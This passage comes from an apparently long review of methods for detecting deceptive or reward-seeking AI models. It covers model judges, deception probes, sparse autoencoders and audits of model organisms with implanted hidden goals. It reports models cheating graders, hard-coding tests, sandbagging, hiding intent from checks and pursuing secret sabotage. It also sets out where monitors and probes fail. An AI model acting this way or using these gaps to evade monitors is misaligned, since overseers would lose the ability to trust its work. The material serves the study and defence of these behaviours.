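Højmark and colleagues separately examined whether the rise occurs because late checkpoints absorb the documents better, or because they reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. They found that neither explanation accounted for the rise. The flat gaps between the other parties alone would not rule out these explanations, because if a model hardly prefers users to EU law, remembering their wishes better will not create a preference. The study's evidence still comes from only one training run of one family of models.

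The documents may also favour one party by accident, for instance if they are more believable about the grader. That could shift every gap in the same direction, but it would not explain a rise between checkpoints trained on the same documents. The training might also change the model in other ways, and the researchers did not compare the copies with the original on a broad range of unrelated tasks.

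A small gap is much harder to interpret than a large one. A null result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that training on the documents failed to implant the beliefs. The researchers had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably, and in complex tasks the models often failed to use what they had learned. Future models may also notice that the beliefs were implanted and hide their reaction. The method was meant to avoid the problem of models recognising tests, and this would bring it back.

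Outsiders will rarely be able to run the test, because they would need permission to train copies of the model. A developer can run it, and could repeat it during training to get an early warning. Reading the model's reasoning takes less work but misses cases. On tasks designed to tempt them, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

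### Letting a model apply a written specification

A program cannot check some requirements. For instance, it cannot check the firm's rule that the agent must report when it cannot do the job, because the report could take any form. Developers often give such rules to a language model, together with the output, and ask whether the output complies. For example, Anthropic reports a score for "constitutional adherence", which measures how well a model follows the company's written description of how Claude should behave, and says that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6.

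Having a model judge outputs against a written standard has advantages over asking people whether they like an answer. Others can read and criticise the standard, and the judge applies the same text to every output. The judge can also be very consistent. When Ghosh had Sonnet 5.5 judge the same runs twice, the two passes agreed with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.99, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

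But a consistent judge can still be wrong, because it can repeat the same mistake every time. Different judges can also disagree. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked models to rebuild existing programs, gave them internet access and told them not to cheat. Nine judges from three families of models then decided whether they had, for instance by looking up the original source code. By majority vote, the three stronger models cheated on 20–36% of tasks, but the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks. If a single dissenter counts as disagreement, the judges could reach these disagreement rates by each erring independently on only 6–9% of tasks. Even so, one judge's verdict would be a poor basis for accusing a model of cheating on a particular task.

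The available measurements vary a great deal with the difficulty of the material:

| Source | What the judge had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Which answer a reply commits to | Final verdict matched hand labels in 86.4% of 150 examples |
| Ghosh | Whether an agent cheated on a single function | Caught 55 of 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs |
| Zhong and colleagues | The same, on LiveCodeBench | Caught 86–89% of cheats |
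| Zhong and colleagues | The same, on SWE-bench | Caught 42–65% of cheats |
| *ProgramBench* | Whether a model cheated in rebuilding a program | Nine judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks |

The judges in these studies tend to err towards leniency. Ghosh's judge flagged five honest runs, all of which contained something odd, such as an attempt to install software without a network connection. But the judges on SWE-bench missed between a third and more than half of the cheats. In one missed cheat, the task was to make a program prefer the new names of two settings over outdated ones, but the altered test required the opposite. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied the test and explained that it was preserving backward compatibility, and the judge, Claude Opus 4, accepted the excuse.

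A model judge can bring human approval back into the measurement, because it might make the same mistakes as a human rater. Most judges are chat models trained partly on people's ratings. This training may not matter much where the specification is precise. Where it uses a word like "misleading" or "reasonable", the judge has to interpret the word using what it has learned, which probably includes the raters' preference for confident explanations. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, for example, favoured long arguments. If a developer trains a model to satisfy the judge, the judge becomes a reward model that works from a written specification.

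Another worry is that a judge may be lenient towards models from its own family. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for that model, thezvi objects that most of the evaluation consists of Claude judging Claude with little or no human supervision. Ghosh's judge also came from the same family as the agents it judged. Its perfect score shows that such a judge need not be lenient on simple cases, but doesn't show whether this holds for harder ones.

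Evaluators can give the judge less to decide. Ren and colleagues found that asking a judge directly whether a model's statement matched its belief was unreliable, so they had the judge extract the stated answer and the believed answer, then used a program to compare them. Similarly, evaluators can replace "Did the agent mislead the programmer?" with "Does the report mention that the function handles only the test orders?", which is nearly a question of fact.

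Impossible tasks can also be used to measure how many cheats a judge catches, because they supply undisputed examples of cheating. The earlier formula for correcting an approval score also applies here. Suppose a judge flags 20% of an agent's runs on ordinary repair jobs. If it catches 42–50% of cheats, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on SWE-bench, and never flags honest work, the real cheating rate is between 40% and 48%. This assumes that cheats on ordinary jobs are as easy to spot as those on impossible ones. An evaluator can check that only by having people inspect a sample of the runs the judge passed.

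## Looking for evidence inside the model

The tests described so far use only a model's inputs and outputs. Anyone with access to the weights can also use white-box methods, which examine the calculations in between. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, typically several thousand, called activations. Software can record activations and change them while the model is running.

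The coding agent with a clean record on 3,000 repair jobs could have been trying to write working code or just trying to pass the checks. Only an agent trying to pass the checks has to work out what the firm will check, so the two kinds of agent may have different activations even when they write the same code. Santos-Grueiro's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only concerns behavioural evidence. Researchers would still have to find the difference and work out what it means.

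### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show under each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. One such plan might tamper with the camera so that the footage shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict that footage correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering internally. In this sense it "knows" about the tampering, and the problem is to get it to report what it knows.

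An obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the system's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the answers for simple cases that they fully understand. The trouble is that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The *direct translator* converts what the system has represented into an answer.
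- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage, and gives that answer.

In simple cases people are right, so the two reporters agree. The reporters disagree when a plan is too complicated for people to follow, which is when we need the reporter. Human mistakes in the training data give the human simulator an advantage. If 2% of the labels are wrong, it can score 100% by reproducing the errors, while the direct translator scores 98%.

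The same could happen with a reporter attached to the coding agent. The firm trains the reporter on short functions that programmers can check, then asks it whether a long function prices every order correctly. A human simulator would answer "yes" whenever a programmer who saw the green ticks would, so the measurement would be another form of human approval.

One proposed fix is to reward reporters whose answers change when the system's internal state changes, since a human simulator needs nothing from that state except the predicted footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories a person would find believable. Its answers would then depend on the state without reporting anything in it.

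### Building a deception probe

The simplest instrument is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential probe for deception in 2025. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe how they rebuilt it at the UK's AI Security Institute:

1. *Contrasting examples.* Pair the beginnings of factual statements with instructions either to be honest or to deceive.
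2. *Activations.* Run the model on these texts and record the activations at one layer for the last five tokens.
3. *Classifier.* Give each number in the activations a weight, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones.
4. *Threshold.* Score the model's answers to ordinary requests, averaging over the tokens of each answer. Set the threshold so that the probe flags only 1% of them.
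5. *New settings.* Test the probe on kinds of deception that were not in its training examples.

The classifier estimates the probability of deception as 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and b is a constant. Probes take little compute because the model has already calculated h.

Studies often report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one (0.5 for guessing). AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses a probe has to choose one, and the choice can change the result considerably. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of the averages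 for whole answers. When they corrected this in their replication, the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

### When the lies come from training

Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a prompt asked for with lies that a model learned in training. For the second kind, they made 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known fault. For example, one always assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag.

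| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first and third detectors performed close to chance on the trained lies. They also failed when the researchers instructed an unmodified model to hide what it assumed about the user's gender, so their failure seems to come from the type of lie. The second detector did well on the instructed version (0.85), which suggests that training caused its lower score on the trained lies. A language model that read the organisms' chains of thought did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. But the researchers kept only lies in which the chain of thought showed the hidden belief, which favours this method.

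Better probes have since recovered much of this loss. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, each labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicted something it had reason to believe. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. They also insert a question into the conversation, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and compare the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

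The researchers tested these probes on eight model organisms with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. In one comparison, two organisms denied having a goal that only one of them had. The researchers removed the chains of thought so that nothing in the text showed which denial was false, and the probe still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. A probe that only imitated a person's opinion of the text could not have done this, so the result is some evidence that the probe is not a human simulator, at least for goals that researchers have planted.

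However, the researchers got similar results without a probe by comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie. Across the eight organisms, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this comparison and 0.908 for the large probe. Anyone who reports a white-box result on hidden goals should therefore report this simpler measure too.

### Catching sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether probes can monitor agents. In a set of tasks called SHADE-Arena, some agents had secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. The researchers used probes to detect, after every step, whether the agent had begun the side task. On the largest Qwen model tested, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. At a 1% false alarm rate, one probe caught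 25–28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3 did by reading the transcript.

The comparison is a little unfair to the text monitors, which didn't have the secret instructions, while the probe read the activations of an agent that did. But the probe can't have relied on the instructions alone, because the steps before the sabotage began counted as innocent. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the test's own innocent steps, which is a bigger limitation. In real use, an evaluator has to set the threshold on other data, where the false-alarm rate may be higher.

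False alarms matter because lies are usually rare. In their best case, the researchers caught 94% of false denials while wrongly flagging 2% of honest answers. If 100 of 100,000 answers were lies, such a probe would flag 94 lies and 1,998 honest answers, so about one in 22 flagged answers would be a lie. The probe would be useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but a poor basis for judging any one of them.

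### Why probes fail in new settings

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on other kinds of deception. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.874 when the model was questioned about an insider trade it had reported on, 0.706 for the report itself, and only 0.606 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

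The information was present in all three cases. A probe trained directly on sandbagging examples reached 0.869, even when limited to the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. Yoo and Skapars then used labelled sandbagging examples to find the directions that carried over best from role-playing to sandbagging. With about 14 of these directions, a probe trained only on role-playing reached 0.832 on sandbagging. When a language model instead chose the directions by reading descriptions of what each seemed to represent, the probe reached 0.662. This lower figure is more realistic, because someone looking for an unknown kind of deception has no labelled examples.

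A probe can even do worse than guessing. If all its training examples come from a model that answers truthfully, what is true always matches what the model is about to say, and the probe may learn to detect the latter. It will then be wrong whenever the model lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that a result below chance does not establish that the model no longer represents the truth. An evaluator cannot conclude anything about what a model represents from the failure of one probe.

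Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They found that all the detectors tended to work better on instructed lies when the model was more capable. They did not test whether this also holds for lies learned in training.

### Listing a model's features

A probe finds only the property its trainers chose. A sparse autoencoder is meant to produce a list of whatever the model represents, without anyone naming the items in advance. Producing that list takes more than reading off single units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things.

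The autoencoder is a second network with two parts. The encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to get Dz, an approximation of h. Training makes Dz as close to h as possible while keeping z sparse. A language model, or less often a researcher, then names each feature based on the texts where it is strongest. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's methods, the company found features in Claude Mythos Preview that it named "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

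Tens of thousands of named features are too many to read through, and most are harmless. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, narrow the search by looking for what is unusual about a model. They trained one shared list of 65,536 features on four reference models, then fitted a new model's activations to that list. They used a second, smaller autoencoder to describe what was left over.

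They tested this by planting objectives in two models, Mistral and Qwen, with a small add-on for each objective. The models learned to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defend Ptolemy's astronomy or bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the planted objective was the feature that best separated transcripts showing it from ordinary ones. On Mistral, the best matching feature from an ordinary autoencoder ranked 12th, and the best match from a method that compares two models ranked 9th. They did not run these comparisons on Qwen.

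The ranking required transcripts already known to show the model pursuing the objective. A person reading them would have noticed the dessert too. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find the internal cause of a known behaviour, which is easier than discovering an objective nobody suspects.

The atlas can also miss a fault that the reference models share. If all four special-cased tests, the shared list would include features for special-casing, and a fifth model that did the same would look normal.

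### Directions for traits and personas

Researchers can also represent a trait by a single direction. They record the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first to get a list of numbers, d. They can then measure how strongly the trait is present by how far the activations point along d, and adding a multiple of d while the model runs should strengthen the trait. Wu and Che did something similar with their features by contrasting refusal with compliance. Strengthening the refusal features raised Mistral's refusals of harmful requests from 28% to 58% and Qwen's from 74% to 98%. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

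Some researchers think such traits belong to whole characters, or personas, that a model can take on. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that behaviour carries over between settings through these personas. If so, probes aimed at the persona might generalise better than probes trained on raw activations.

Personas also make it harder to inspect a model before release. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model organism to steer business customers towards an invented cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on the free plan. The probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers, with 2% false alarms. When a free user asked about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, which is no better than chance. An auditor who asked as a free user would therefore have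 found nothing, with or without a probe. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users may in some sense not believe it has the goal.

### Models that describe activations in words

The most ambitious tool is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe them or answer questions about them. Researchers call such models activation oracles or activation verbalizers. An auditor can ask them open-ended questions without first deciding which property to look for.

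A fluent description can be wrong, because the describer may guess from the topic what the other model is likely to be thinking, just as a human simulator would. A description is more convincing if it contains something the describer could not have inferred from the text, and if changing the activations it refers to changes what the model does.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe failed on the organism that did badly at mathematics on purpose, so they used activation oracles to investigate. They concluded that the model probably didn't believe it had the hidden goal when they asked about it, and that the probe was therefore working correctly. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, which supports their explanation. Still, evaluators who explain a probe's misses by saying that the model had no belief to detect need independent evidence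 of what the model believed each time. Otherwise, no result could count against the probe.

### What laboratories found in 2026

Anthropic now uses several of these instruments in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. According to the notes in *Section 4b*, an automated system sampled transcripts during the training of Mythos Preview and looked for features linked to reward hacking, deception and awareness of being tested.

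In *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov describes a task that prohibited macros. The model used them anyway and added a variable called No_macro_used, set to "True", which did nothing. Its written reasoning did not mention deceiving anybody, but an activation verbalizer described the model's internal state as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". This description is plausible, but it adds less evidence than it seems to, because the useless variable is suspicious on its own and a person who saw it might have written the same thing.

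Anthropic also looked for unstated awareness of tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, another set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Counted by single turns of the conversation, the results were:

| What the evidence showed | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
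| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the text only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

A monitor that only read the text would have missed most of the model's awareness of being tested, but the internal method also missed a lot. The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and the activations clearly showed awareness in only about a quarter of those (0.3% of all turns). Either the two methods measure different things, or the internal method misses many cases and its 6.5% estimate is too low.

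Later models showed similar signs. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 says the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity shows it is aware that these actions are transgressive. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in coding tasks with a particular risk of cheating the grader, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes and actively exploited it in about 6%. In real use the figure was about 3%. The awareness seems to have affected how the model presented its work, for instance by making it hedge more, but not the code itself.

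For newer models, Anthropic counts only transcripts in which the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a particular choice. The 29% for Mythos Preview also includes transcripts where the awareness made no difference, so it can't be compared with the shares cheema reports, such as the 43% mentioned earlier for Mythos 5.2.

### Suppressing awareness of tests

To find out how a model would have behaved if it had not recognised a test, researchers can identify the features or directions that represent test awareness, subtract them while the model runs, and repeat the test. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview.

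If the model misbehaves more often after the subtraction, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But subtracting anything from the activations can damage the model, and that damage alone may make it behave worse. Researchers should therefore also subtract random directions of the same size and check that these do not have the same effect.

If the model's behaviour stays the same, awareness of being tested may not affect it, or the researchers may have removed only part of that awareness. An independent measurement, such as asking the altered model whether it is in a test, can help to decide between these explanations.

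For Mythos 5.2, cheema complained that Anthropic gave hardly any estimate of this effect. The experiment by peralice described earlier provides some outside evidence. It tested Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when a line in the prompt identified the task as a benchmark. This suggests that the effect could be large, although the experiment covered only one environment and added awareness instead of removing it.

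### Should assurance depend on internal evidence?

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, argue that developers should treat understanding a model's internal workings as a basic requirement for alignment, and design models with it in mind. RLHF and adversarial testing deal with outputs, but a model can produce acceptable outputs through unsafe reasoning. Researchers can also test claims about mechanisms by experiment. If someone claims that a part of the network causes a behaviour, others can alter that part and see whether the behaviour changes.

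They contrast this with popular tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. They cite an example in which researchers trained a model to decide by a sensitive attribute, such as race, and manipulated the explanation to show a harmless one, such as age, instead.

Sengupta and colleagues' argument that behavioural evidence is not enough agrees with the results on identifiability, but it doesn't show that current internal methods can replace that evidence. They say that tracing mechanisms is not yet practical in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that untested interpretations can turn into "explanation theater". Hollinsworth and colleagues showed that probes can run on models of that size, but a probe detects a property without showing how the model uses it.

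Cooney and colleagues distinguish the modest hope that lie detectors will be one of several tools that help auditors from the ambitious hope that they could support confident claims about what a model believes. An example of such a claim is that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has goal G. They consider the ambitious hope well out of reach for current methods. Hollinsworth and colleagues' later results come closer to this, but the same probe that detected 94% of one model's false denials detected almost none when the model took on another persona.

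### Disputed labels

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they know are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators, but it is probably following an instinct. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be reacting to the name. The serious risk comes from strategic deception, where a system acts because of what it expects someone to believe. A detector that works on reflexes may miss this kind of deception.

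Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. When a prompt casts a model as a secret agent who has to reassure the president, the model may be writing fiction, and writing a character who lies is not lying. The prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think Gemini is better described as having adopted a false belief than as lying.

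These doubts apply to published data. In one set of examples, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous biology, supposedly to avoid helping a weapon-maker. When Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answers marked as correct, it disagreed with those answers in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. In an early version of the same test, Gemma 3 gave a wrong answer but then told the user that it was deliberately disrupting their plan, so it was not really deceiving them.

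Altering the activations shows what an internal state does but not what we should call it, so it can't settle these disputes. It can help to alter the situation instead. If the coding agent's misleading report is strategic, it should change when the programmer mentions having read the code, whereas a reflexive one would probably stay the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by looking for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intention. Their approach still requires evidence of what the model believes, and it leaves out true but misleading statements, such as "all twelve tests pass".

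### Whether the model uses what the tools find

A feature can be active because the text mentions deception, without influencing what the model does next. Summarising a spy novel, for example, would presumably activate such features. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that steering features labelled as deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. Either the labels were wrong, or the lying depended on many parts of the network that no single feature captured.

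The right answer to this objection is to intervene on the activations, which researchers commonly do in three ways. In *ablation*, they remove a feature and check whether the behaviour stops. In *steering*, they add the feature and check whether the behaviour appears. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, researchers could run the coding agent once with visible tests and once with hidden ones, then copy one layer's activations from the second run into the first. If the agent now writes a proper function, that layer carried the information that led to special-casing.

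In an ablation test of their planted objectives, Wu and Che suppressed the six most relevant directions during generation. The share of answers that showed the objective fell from 100% to zero, and ordinary answers did not start to show it. They note that such interventions can make answers generic, so it is worth checking that the model can still do unrelated tasks. Yoo and Skapars did not remove their best directions while the model ran, so their descriptions of what those directions represent remain untested.

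Each of these tests has a weakness. After a feature is ablated, another part of the network may take over its function, so a feature can matter even if removing it doesn't change the model's behavior. Steering may push the model into states it never reaches on its own, so a feature that can cause lying may not have caused any lie the model has told.

### What the tools have not covered

The hardest question is how much the tools miss. If an evaluator finds no feature for pursuing the grader's approval, the model may lack one, or the autoencoder may have missed it.

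Evaluators can get a partial answer by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximation and letting the model continue. If the model's predictions hardly change, the listed features contain most of the information those predictions depend on. Wu and Che report that the features in their shared list left 31–53% of the variation in activations unexplained for the four models it was trained on. For two models outside the training set, Mistral and Qwen, the features left 59% and 73% unexplained. Replacing Mistral's activations changed its next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.43 nats, about as much as for the worst of the reference models. The divergence for Qwen was 1.25 nats.

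Even a much better approximation would not be enough, because its average error could be low even if it missed rare behavior. A model that special-cases tests once in 10,000 jobs could depend on a feature whose omission would barely change the average error.

Some behaviors may also have no corresponding feature to list. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no internal representation of a discovered attack, because each one results from searching through possible moves. If deception similarly arose from general reasoning about what works, no single feature would correspond to it, and removing features one by one would not reveal it. Evaluators can estimate how often the tools miss a fault only by using them on models with known faults.

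## Checking the measures on models with known faults

If an evaluator inspects a model and finds nothing wrong, either the model is sound or the tools are poor. Researchers can help to tell which by testing the tools on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known fault. They hand such a model to an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is and see whether the auditor finds it.

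In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to please reward models and to conceal that objective, then asked four teams of people to investigate the model without telling them the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. The methods included examining the model's features with a sparse autoencoder and having the model write the user's next message, where it might reveal what it had learned to hide in its own replies. In a later trial, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

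These trials are hard to repeat because people can't investigate the same model again once they know what its fault is. The 2025 trial also covered only one fault. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a collection of faulty models and had an AI agent investigate them.

### Fifty-six faulty models

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 faults. Some versions hard-code the test cases of impossible programming problems and present the result as a complete solution, much like the twelve lines in the shipping example. Others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise.

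The researchers implanted each fault in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the fault, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained it on 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the fault.

Many of these models admitted the fault when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers collected the confessions, had a language model rewrite them so that they no longer revealed the fault, and trained the models again. One version of this training used only the rewritten answers as examples to follow. The other, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it made the models less likely to confess. Fourteen faults, two ways of implanting them and two ways of discouraging confession give 56 models.

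The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most settings it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the fault, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each setting had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the fault |
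|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. Both black-box tools helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them and returned all the results.

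Petri is an auditing agent that turns a short instruction into a long conversation designed to provoke misconduct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it on each model with 106 standard instructions and gave the investigator the 50 most worrying transcripts. The transcripts helped the investigator detect some faults but made others harder to detect. It identified the models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified the models that withhold help to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. Most of the standard instructions concern high-stakes sabotage, so an evaluator who uses Petri to look for other faults should write instructions that target those faults.

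The scoring is lenient because the investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. All 56 models are faulty, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model.

### Evidence that the investigator could not use

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the fault. Some tools passed this simpler check but did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

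This is partly because the investigator often didn't use its tools. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without automatic prompts. Automatic prompts help because they don't depend on the investigator choosing to use the tool.

Tools can also distract investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that only chatted with it, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering the model towards honesty was worse, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and investigators followed these false leads.

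Even with good evidence, the investigator didn't always form the right hypothesis. On the model that hard-codes test cases, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This feature is closely related to the fault, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hard-coded tests.

Tools did help find some faults. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Chat alone identified this in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in 8 and an activation oracle in 14. Text completion with automatic prompts identified it in 15, so finding this fault did not require looking inside the model.

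A report that a tool "detects" a fault should therefore specify who read the output and whether they already knew what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow with more capable investigators.

### The way a fault was implanted changes the result

The 58.0% for text completion averages very different results. On models trained on documents, the tool found the fault in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and in 82.6% after KTO, so the average for models trained on transcripts must be about 31%. The difference is likely because text completion has the model generate raw text, which is what the document-trained models learned their fault from.

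White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training. After KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and by 3.8 on transcript-trained ones. On transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. If AuditBench had included only the easiest quarter of its models, most of the tools would have looked useful.

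The models in AuditBench also differ in how strongly they show their faults, so some may be easier to catch because they misbehave more. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed most of this difference. They gave small models, with about a billion parameters, one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They implanted each quirk using seven training methods, which they adjusted until the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often.

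The versions still differed greatly in how easily white-box tools could find the quirk. No method of instilling the quirk consistently made it the easiest to find, and the ranking of methods often changed with the quirk, the tool or the original model. Mixing the quirk into one stage of the model's normal post-training, instead of adding it afterwards, gave the most consistent result. These versions were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering.

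Szablewski and colleagues also trained "students" on answers written by the quirky models, using a different original model for each student. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% in the students, even though both showed it about as often. This may be because the usual training data have an unnatural style that leaves its own trace in the model. The students were trained only on ordinary-sounding answers, so they would not acquire that trace.

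The models were tiny and the quirks harmless, so these percentages may not hold for deception in a large model. But the variation makes it risky to rely on a tool that has worked on only one kind of model organism. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on faults that were implanted in several ways but occur at matched rates, and reporting those rates.

A second doubt is whether the models have the intended faults. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 AuditBench models against two criteria set in advance. A model had to show its fault on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show the fault more often than the original model, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points.

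Only seven of the 13 models passed the screening. The six that failed were supposed to flatter users, defer to them, promote themselves, favour Russia, write reward functions with loopholes, or hide messages about AI welfare in training data. A model can fail even if it has the fault. For example, one trained to flatter could fail because the original model already flatters people. Kane and colleagues also screened the smaller Qwen versions of the models, while the success rates above come from the Llama versions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all the Llama versions showed their faults more than the original model did. Still, a tool that works may find nothing in a model that hardly shows its fault, so researchers should screen model organisms like this before using them.

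### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

For a natural fault, nobody has the answer in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, get round this by judging an explanation by its predictions. If a model made a mistake because of something in the prompt, then changing that part of the prompt should prevent the mistake. Their procedure, called CHIVE, has four steps:

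1. Collect 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have a second model pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collect new responses and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have a separate judge check how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

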